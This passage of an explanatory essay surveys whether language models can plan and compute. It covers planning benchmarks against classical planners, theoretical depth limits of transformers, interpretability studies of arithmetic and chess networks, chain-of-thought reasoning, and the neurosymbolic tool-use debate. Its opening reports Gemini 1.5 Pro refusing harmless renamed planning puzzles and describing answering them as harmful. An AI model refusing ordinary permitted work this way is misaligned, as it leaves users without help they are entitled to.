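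Language models did far worse when the problems were renamed. The best model without extended reasoning, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the original problems, but no such model solved even 5% of the renamed ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt the renamed problems, and its responses described answering as harmful.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better when Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, tested a preview version of it.

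| Problems | o1-preview, % solved | o1-preview, seconds per problem | Fast Downward, % solved | Fast Downward, seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, original names | 97.8 | 40 | 100 | 0.12 |
| Blocks, misleading names | 52.8 | 83 | 100 | 0.12 |
| Blocks, random strings as names | 37.3 | 111 | 100 | 0.12 |
| Deliveries, original names | 94 | 84 | 100 | 0.13 |
| Deliveries, random strings as names | 52 | 167 | 100 | 0.13 |

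The gains did not carry over to larger problems. With 6 to 20 blocks and the original names, o1-preview solved 23.6%. When the researchers made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. It did, however, work much better with a verifier than earlier models. Seven rounds of feedback raised its score on the larger block problems to 98.2%, and its score on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban rose from 12.7% to 43.6%.

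### From o1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including block problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt and no tools, while the planners had 30 minutes per task. The plan validator VAL checked every plan. The researchers also made a renamed version of the tasks by replacing every name with a random string.

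| System | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner, 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

These results contradict Kambhampati's claim that language models cannot plan. The penalty for renaming has shrunk from total failure for GPT-4.1 to 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of Gemini's success on the renamed tasks could still be recall, because its working shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains, such as Sokoban, from their structure alone. But it lost seven tasks to renaming in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognised, so recognition seems to have made little difference.

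Other tests of how much language models depend on meaningful names have given mixed results. When Debnath and colleagues renamed the vocabulary of block problems in stages, a language model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, and it produced more malformed and impossible actions at each stage. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), models wrote estimates to guide a planner's search, and these worked better without meaningful names in three domains and worse in two.

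### Cost and guarantees beside an ordinary planner

Planners still need less hardware and cost less to run. Corrêa and colleagues' planners ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on graphics chips. In the earlier tests, 100 problems cost $42 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o, while Fast Downward ran almost free on a personal computer.

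A cheap model with a verifier can also beat an expensive model that doesn't have one. On the calendar problems, GPT-4o mini scored 97% for $2.48, using up to 50 rounds with a verifier, while OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94% for $2.70.

A language model can also write a program that plans for a whole domain, and the program then runs without the model. The programs in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* solved 563 problems, compared with 557 for the planner LAMA, although they did very poorly in some domains.

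Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and without the plan validator VAL, a user could not have told which of its plans to trust. Scorpion Maidu failed on 126, but a sound planner returns no plan when it fails, rather than an invalid one. Planners also remain well ahead of language models on tasks that require the shortest possible plan.

Planners often run out of time when they must guarantee the shortest plan. In LLM+P, a planner with that requirement had 200 seconds and solved 20% of the barman tasks and 10% of the tyre-changing tasks. A setting that accepted any valid plan solved 100% and 90%, respectively. Planning problems can become so much harder as they get larger that no planner solves them all in a reasonable time, and sending them to a solver instead of a language model does not remove that limit.

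### Wrong translations

If a model translates 30% of problems correctly, the whole pipeline can be reliably right on only about 30%.

Measured accuracy varies widely with the task. *Planetarium* (2024) tests whether a model's PDDL file means the same as the English description. One goal can be written correctly in many ways, so comparing the file's text with a reference answer is not enough. In the three-block problem, adding "C is on the table" to the goal changes nothing, since C cannot be anywhere else. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that more than 96% of the files models wrote for this benchmark had valid syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning.

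In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) found much higher accuracy, between just over 92% and 96%, when six models translated the informal goals of video game testers. The models had to write only goals, not whole problems. The failures came from ambiguous wording and from things the game's formal description could not express.

A language model that must also write the domain file can fail in more ways. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), freely available models often made syntax errors, such as writing "preconditions" where PDDL requires "precondition". GPT models made fewer of these errors but often got the meaning wrong.

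Errors in the domain file are the most serious because the verifier usually relies on the same file. If the file omits the condition that the robot's hand must be empty before it picks up a block, the planner may produce a plan in which the robot holds two blocks at once, and VAL will accept it. Language models are poor at finding such errors. In a preliminary experiment in *Text2World* (2025), a model judging whether PDDL domains contained semantic errors was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

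### From puzzles to open-ended tasks

Travel planning is the closest of these tests to everyday work, and it shows how inaccurate a formal model of the world can be. An example itinerary in the benchmark's prompt books a "Refurbished Room in Bushwick!" for a stay in Charlotte, North Carolina. Bushwick is in New York, but the benchmark's data lists the room under Charlotte, so a verifier that uses this data would not catch the error.

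Belova and colleagues, who want to build formal structures for fields that lack them, claim that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people had already built exact languages. The planning results are consistent with this claim, since PDDL is such a language, but they cannot be used to test it because every task came with its rules already written. Kambhampati and colleagues propose a less laborious approach, in which a language model drafts the rules of a domain and an expert corrects them once. The expert is essential because of the error rates described above.

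No program can certify that an essay is good or that guests will enjoy a wedding, and Kambhampati and colleagues accept that language models may have to judge such matters without a guarantee. Their model for complex work is space mission planning, where each specialist or program can find faults in a plan but none can certify all of it. Under this approach, a verifier that checks only dates and budgets is still useful because it removes some bad plans.

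The value of an outside checker depends on how much of the task it covers. With ten rounds of verifier feedback, o1-preview's score on travel itineraries rose from 10% to 65%, and the cost for 180 requests rose from $68 to $432. Those verifiers covered everything the benchmark scored. For an ordinary traveller, they would check the flights, the budget and the room rules, but not whether the trip was worth taking.

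## What trained networks compute internally

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more planning tasks than a competition-winning planner, but we cannot tell from its score how it solved them. A language model produces each token in one forward pass, which sends the input once through every layer of the network. On the absorption view, a large enough network should learn to carry out the steps of a symbolic program within its forward passes. It might instead learn many rules of thumb that usually give the same answers as the program but could fail on unusual inputs.

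Arguments about what trained networks compute often conflate three claims. The first is that a network can represent an algorithm, meaning that some setting of its weights carries out the algorithm. The second is that training finds such a setting. The third is that the trained network still follows the algorithm on inputs unlike its training examples. The small transformers that learned to multiply only under a special training schedule show that a network can represent an algorithm that ordinary training does not find.

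### What one pass can compute

Suppose someone rearranges a row of five cups many times. The input lists the rearrangements, and the task is to give the final order. Going through the list one item at a time takes 1,000 steps for 1,000 rearrangements. Combining neighbours in parallel is faster. Rearrangements 1 and 2 together amount to a single rearrangement, and so do 3 and 4, so each round halves the list. Eight rearrangements take three rounds, and 1,000 take ten.

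Each layer of a transformer processes all the tokens at once, but the layers run one after another, and their number stays the same however long the input is. If a method needs more sequential rounds for longer lists, the network will therefore run out of layers when the list is long enough, unless another method needs fewer rounds.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that one forward pass of a transformer can compute only what a circuit with a fixed number of layers can. The circuit's gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), and the number of gates can grow at most polynomially with the input length. Theorists call this class of problems TC⁰. The proof assumes that the network stores its numbers with limited precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision than any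 practical network uses. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallel design that makes transformers fast to train, and they expect any equally parallel architecture to have a similar limit.

Solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a logical formula can be true probably lie beyond a single pass. This is not certain because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). Planning in its general form is provably harder than anything in TC⁰. But multiplication lies within TC⁰, so GPT-5.5's correct nine-digit products do not conflict with the theory.

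The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length and answers that are always right. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated what a network of ordinary size can do. Tracking a state, such as the order of the cups, through *n* changes takes at most

4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A network with 32 layers, like the smaller Llama models, can therefore handle 64 changes, and one with 80 layers can handle about 262,000. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

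They also show that 32 layers are enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network of 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion. However, the construction needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, about two million for 128 points and 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, which limits its practical use.

Extra width is a poor substitute for extra layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a network with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the length of the input.

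### Whether training finds the method

To test whether training finds the solutions the theory allows, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of the cup problem, with up to 1,024 rearrangements each. They recorded how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95% accurate, and kept the best of several runs for each size. According to their fitted lines, a network with six layers and a width of 512 can follow about 23 rearrangements. Doubling its width adds about seven. Doubling the layers instead, to 12, raises the total to about 55, and 24 layers raise it to about 310.

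Each doubling of the list's length required 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the theoretical construction. This suggests that the networks learned something like the method of combining neighbours, though the evidence is their accuracy and not an inspection of their weights. The networks were trained on sequences of the same lengths as those they were tested on, so the experiment does not test the claim about unfamiliar inputs.

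A network that cannot always be right may still be right most of the time, so *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. The cup problem has 60 possible answers, because the researchers allow only rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, and they put its ceiling at 1 in 60, the accuracy of guessing. Small transformers that had to answer directly did well on short lists, but their accuracy fell to the ceiling as the lists grew. Networks with more layers stayed accurate on longer lists. Networks that wrote down the order of the cups after every step solved lists of every length tested.

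The ceiling for the cup problem must rest on an unproven assumption, at least at the precision that Merrill and Sabharwal consider. A program can solve the problem in polynomial time, so proving that TC⁰ circuits cannot would settle the question that Kolaitis and Sengupta describe as open.

### Programs written into the weights

Researchers can also choose a network's weights by hand so that it carries out a particular program. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper describes a seven-layer transformer that divides small whole numbers. To divide 17 by 5, the first layer marks every position whose number is a multiple of 5 and stores the quotient there: 1 at position 5, 2 at position 10 and 3 at position 15. In the second layer, each position copies the quotient from the nearest marked position at or before it, so position 17 receives a 3. Later layers count the positions up to 17 that hold a 3,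 except the first. That leaves positions 16 and 17, so the remainder is 2.

Their 2022 paper goes further and constructs a transformer that works as an interpreter. The transformer takes a gate-by-gate description of a circuit, along with the circuit's input values, and computes the circuit's output. This works for any TC⁰ circuit, so one set of weights can run many different programs.

These constructions prove that a transformer can represent division or an interpreter, but they are not evidence that training produces either. People worked out the weights, whereas training has to find them from examples, and many other weights may fit the same examples, including some that fail on other inputs. The division network also relies on a simplified form of attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer.

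Copying an interpreter into a commercial model's weights would add a symbolic component that people had designed. If the model then became more reliable, that would support the design version of the hybrid thesis and count against the absorption view.

### Probes, interventions and arithmetic

Researchers have to examine a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to find out what training produces. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from these activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not be using it. The probe may also be computing the fact itself, so researchers compare it with probes trained on raw input or on the activations of a network with random weights.

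An intervention changes some of a network's activations during a forward pass. If the output changes too, the output depends on those activations. Researchers still have to work out what that part of the network computes.

Small networks trained for a single task sometimes learn a recognisable algorithm. Several studies have found one for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. One way to do such sums is to treat each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network can add angles with nothing more than multiplication and addition, because

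cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) doubted in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that such findings would extend to general language models. They studied four models, mainly the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, on short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68, with no number above 1,000. Llama 3 reads each of these numbers as a single token.

They first ran the model on a different sum, such as 21 + 17, and saved its activations. They then ran it on 226 − 68 and replaced the activations of one component at a time with the saved ones. A component matters if the swap makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely. A few attention components copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network, which process each position separately, then produced the answer. Together, these components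 accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these sums.

Within each of those later layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) produced most of the layer's effect on the answer, and most of them responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of answers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even. The network can reach an answer by combining several of these rules, though no single rule gives it. For example, 158 is the only result made more likely both by neurons that raise the probability of results from 150 to 160 and by neurons that raise the probability of results ending in 8. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

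They tested the account by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one pattern cut accuracy on sums that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and cut accuracy on other sums by less. The model also got some sums wrong even though many of these neurons covered them, because the neurons' combined support for the right answer was too weak. In Pythia, a model with public checkpoints from its training, the same kind of mechanism explained most of the arithmetic from the earliest checkpoint at which the model could do sums well.

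The evidence is good for these models and this range of numbers. But the researchers defined the patterns themselves, and they note that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently. They also suggested that better arithmetic might require fundamental changes to training and architecture. Newer models are now far better at arithmetic, but GPT-5.5's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it has learned an algorithm or a much larger set of heuristics.

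The difference matters most outside the training range, where an algorithm would still work but a rule about results between 150 and 180 would not.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, plays chess by combining a neural network with a tree search. The network also plays well alone, choosing a move in a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether the network considers later moves or relies only on patterns in the current position. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, which makes it easier to find where the network stores information about a move.

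Researchers collected 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker version does not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers changed each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied the network's activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time.

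Replacing the activations on the third move's square (the rook's move, counting each player's turn as one move) did unusual damage. In the tenth layer, it would typically cut a 50% probability of the right first move to 13%. Replacing those on the most important other square, leaving aside the changed square and the first move's square, would cut it only to about 37%. One attention component often passed information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that connection to zero did more damage than removing the component's other 4,095 connections together.

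A probe could predict the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. Jenner and colleagues did not work out the network's whole procedure, and they followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Their puzzles were also unusual, since they kept only about one in 40 of the original set.

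Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. How far it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

This partly supports the absorption view, because the network does in one pass some of what a search program does explicitly. But Leela's network learned to choose moves by imitating the results of a tree search, so its look-ahead is also an example of the training version of the hybrid thesis.

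### Plans in a Sokoban network

A network can also learn to plan without imitating a search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned Sokoban from reward alone, with no built-in model of how the game works. In the version used, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

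The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. A probe that used the network's activations for just that square did far better than one that used the visible board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

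The network revised its routes as it computed. In one example, it started with a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. It extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, much like a bidirectional search. When Bush and colleagues changed the stored plans directly, the network's behaviour changed to match. This intervention justifies calling the arrows plans, since the probes alone could have picked up a by-product of the network's decisions.

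Unlike a transformer limited to a single pass, this network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries a memory from one move to the next. It plays better when given extra computing time, an ability that emerged in training along with its plans. A fixed-depth pass provably cannot solve Sokoban in general, but the proof does not apply to boards that are always 8 × 8.

The result is evidence against the idea that a network can plan only if its architecture or training data includes a planner. The evidence is weaker for the training data, because the game itself is an exact program that decides whether each level has been solved.

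### Right answers that the network discards

A network can contain a working algorithm without its output following it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined the move that Leela's chess network would choose if its computation ended after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move was the top choice in a middle layer but not in the final output, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved under the same selection rules. Nearly half of the 8,648 end in checkmate.

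The look-ahead still worked in these positions. The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests and found similar patterns, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The network's separate output for estimating the chance of winning also rated the position after the right move as better in 97% of cases.

The likely cause was a preference for safe play that grew stronger in the last layers. In 87% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. Caution is sensible in most of the positions a chess network trains on, but it produces mistakes in the rare ones where a sacrifice wins.

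Tree search largely avoids this mistake. The network is trained to predict the share of search effort that goes to each move, and in these puzzles almost all of it goes to the right one. For Leela, at least, explicit search is still worth running after training, even though the network has learned some look-ahead.

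## Searching and calculating in a chain of thought

Leela's network sometimes finds the right move in its middle layers and then discards it, but a separate tree search usually recovers it. A language model can search without a separate program, because it can write down its intermediate steps, read them back and try a different approach.

### What written working adds

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits what it can compute in a single pass. A chain of thought lifts this limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the text serves as memory and the next pass can start from the result of the last. In the cup problem, a network that writes down the order after every rearrangement needs only enough layers to apply one rearrangement, however long the list is.

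*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much computation a chain of thought makes possible by comparing transformers with a Turing machine, a simplified computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. In the paper's construction, each token records one step of the machine: its new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the network adds up the past moves to get the position, then looks up the last token that wrote there.

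A chain of *t* tokens can therefore reproduce *t* steps of a Turing machine. Conversely, a Turing machine needs roughly *t*² steps to reproduce *t* tokens, provided the chain is at least as long as the input. So transformers with a polynomial number of written steps (one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. These include systems of linear equations, which a transformer probably can't solve in a single pass. Chains that grow only with the logarithm of the input's length add very little. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that there is no length beyond which longer chains stop helping. For any reasonable budget of *r* steps, where *r* is at least the input's length, some problems need more than *r* steps but no more than *r*^1.01.

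These theorems prove that suitable weights exist without showing that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal chose the weights by hand and used a simplified form of attention. They also thought a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably be impractical. Real models have a fixed context window, the most text they can read at once, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example.

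The theory supports neither side of the argument about hybrids. A transformer with enough written steps can solve exactly the same class of problems as an ordinary program running in polynomial time, so a code interpreter adds nothing to what the transformer can compute in principle. The interpreter can still be more reliable and use much less computation.

Models depend heavily on writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 correctly answers about half of the questions that take a person three minutes.

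### Searching in text

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3 and 7 and the target is 17. A written search might start with 3 + 7 = 10, which leaves 2 and 10. These can make 12, 8, 20 or 5, but not 17. The search then returns to the original numbers and tries 2 × 7 = 14, followed by 14 + 3 = 17. A conventional program would store the untried options in memory, whereas a language model can find them by looking back at the text it has written.

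In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer from scratch on written searches like this one, including the dead ends. Its search accuracy was 25% higher than that of models trained only on the steps of the best solution. Conventional solvers had generated the 500,000 training searches, only 57% of which reached a correct answer, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), notes that the record of an exhaustive search can be too long for a model to read. Gandhi and colleagues therefore used shorter searches guided by rules of thumb, though these find fewer solutions.

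*Beyond A\** (2024) trained a model called Searchformer on records of A\*, a standard search algorithm that always extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost remaining. Searchformer first learned to imitate these records, then trained on shorter ones that still ended in the best plan. It eventually found plans in fewer search steps than the A\* program it had imitated. Fewer steps do not mean less computation, because Searchformer needs many passes through a network to write out a step that A\* performs in a few instructions.

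Neither model uses a search program when it runs, as the absorption view predicts. However, both learned from text that a symbolic search program had produced, which fits the training version of the hybrid thesis.

Reasoning models also try, check and backtrack, though they learn to do so mainly from rewards for right answers. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to check every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed while working on a set of puzzles. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it proposed wrong solutions first and the right one late. On the hardest, it never found a right solution and often stuck to an early wrong one. The model could backtrack, but it was evidently poor at judging when to do so.

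Newer models seem to write less for the same purposes. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) took two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8) and divided their reasoning on mathematics problems into short episodes. The models differed much more in the total length of their reasoning than in the length of each episode.

### How small errors add up

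As with the carries in a long addition, *n* steps that are each right with probability *p* all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Completing a million steps with a 90% chance of success would require an error rate of about one in ten million.

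A model that notices its mistakes can do much better. If it is right 99.9% of the time at each step and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective accuracy is 99.99% per step, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. This requires the model to recognise its own errors, but the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also hide it. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) studied reasoning models that had to work out in text what a program would do. For each wrong answer, it identified the first program statement that the model got wrong, after which the error spread through the rest of the working.

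### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks must move from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, one moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the rest back on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The other three were a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, Blocks World, and River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

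The reasoning models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost nothing on larger ones. DeepSeek-R1 solved the Tower of Hanoi 18.2% of the time with eight disks and hardly ever with nine. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

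In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he credits mostly to Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) attributed the failures to the experiment's design. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so listing the moves for 13 disks takes about 82,000, more than the models could produce. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short. Shojaee and colleagues had also counted as failures the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they were mostly right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for a firm result.

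Shojaee and colleagues later removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that most models failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. The output limit also cannot explain the failures on Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, since a full list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before they reached the limit.

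Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more errors per move as the puzzle grew, perhaps because it lost track of longer plans. It made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. A constant error rate does not explain this pattern. A model with a 1-in-40 chance of error at every move would typically go wrong around move 40, but it would also solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time.

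Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To get around output limits, they asked for a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still struggled from around eight disks. Two copies of the model that discussed the moves did worse, and often moved disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

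River Crossing gave the opposite result once the researchers used only solvable versions. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. This is easier than it looks because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. Every agent stays with their own actor, and the same two trips repeat until everyone is across, which takes 197 trips. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, which have few valid solutions and no repeating pattern like this one.

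Lawsen was therefore right that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues were also right that the reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure in text. Neither result shows that the models could not reason, because a person working without notes would also make mistakes over 255 moves.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write long reasoning. Each call to the model received the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return only the next move and the resulting position.

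Ordinary software collected several answers for each move and accepted one when it was *k* votes ahead of every alternative. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. If each answer is right with probability *p* greater than one half, the vote then picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If *p* is 99.9%, a lead of one vote means the first answer wins, and a million moves have practically no chance of success. A lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Each further vote makes an error about a thousand times rarer, so a task a thousand times longer needs a lead of only one more vote.

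This method depends on splitting the task into single moves. A model that wrote 1,000 moves per call, at 99% accuracy per move, would get all of them right about once in 23,000 attempts, so the correct list would almost never appear often enough to win a vote.

Voting also depends on different calls making different mistakes. In two trial runs on 10,000 random positions, no position produced an error both times. But some moves were more error-prone than others, and answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for short ones. The software therefore discarded answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. It required a lead of three votes, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

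The accuracy of single moves hardly changed with the number of disks, although accuracy per move had fallen in long solutions written as one text. This suggests that the length of the working caused much of the loss of accuracy in the Apple experiment, but the two studies used different prompts and mostly different models. *LEAD* (2026), which uses one-move calls as a baseline, gives the same reason for their advantage, since a call that never sees earlier working cannot be misled by mistakes in it. However, a call that receives a wrong position has no earlier working to check it against.

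No part of the system checked the moves against the rules, so its success is evidence that a language model can carry out a very long exact computation without a verifier. However, people supplied the strategy, and a conventional program stored the position and counted the votes. People also divided the task into steps, and few real tasks can be divided so cleanly.

### Long calculations in 2026

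Strong models still failed at longer chains of thought in more recent tests. *LongCoT* is a benchmark of 2,500 problems in mathematics, chemistry, computer science, chess and logic. Each step of a problem is easy for a leading model, but the steps depend on each other, and working through them takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens. When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%.

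Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, in *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, tested eight reasoning models on logical deductions of increasing depth. The hardest had a depth of 22 and a text of 62,000 tokens, far less than the million tokens some models accept. All eight fell to chance level as depth increased. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) returned to the Tower of Hanoi with newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and reported the same pattern of accumulating errors followed by sudden collapse.

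These results support the tool version for long calculations, but they may already be out of date. GPT-5.5 multiplies far more accurately without written steps than GPT-5.2 did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more planning tasks than Gemini 3 Pro. If the error rate per step fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, a chain could be about ten times longer and just as reliable.

### The cost of calculating in text

Even a model that never made a mistake would calculate very inefficiently. Writing out the solution to the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about 10.5 million tokens, at ten tokens per move. A network with eight billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, or 160 billion per move. A short program for the same puzzle needs perhaps a hundred processor instructions per move, so it uses over a billion times less computation.

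Long texts add to the problem because, as Le and colleagues note, each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Writing ten times as much therefore takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this growth by keeping each call short, but their method needed at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total.

Writing a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi takes a model about as much work for 15 disks as for 20, since only one number changes. But writing it requires a known procedure. Shojaee and colleagues note that standard programs for their puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so a correct program is weak evidence that a model worked out the solution. For the same reason, they barred the models from using tools.

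Reasoning in text has an advantage when no short program can carry out the individual steps. Sorting 1,000 customer complaints by how urgent they sound takes 1,000 judgements that a language model can make and a short program can't. A program can then sort the complaints using those judgements, but it can't correct the ones the model got wrong.

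## Whether using tools and harnesses confirms the hybrid thesis

A language model that rates the urgency of complaints and uses a program to sort them is a neurosymbolic system under the broad definition. Millions of people now use systems like this. Gary Marcus takes their success as proof that he was right about hybrids, while his critics see these systems as neural networks that have learned to use a computer.

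### Marcus's evidence

Marcus (2025) based the claim in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* on two models that can write Python and run it in an interpreter. He cited Chollet's view that a language model combined with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic. He also pointed to results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions, on which xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% on its own and 38.6% with tools, according to Scientific American. Marcus concluded that symbolic tools were producing large gains while additional training computation brought diminishing returns. But the tools included web search, so some of the 13-point gain may come from looking things up rather than from exact calculation.

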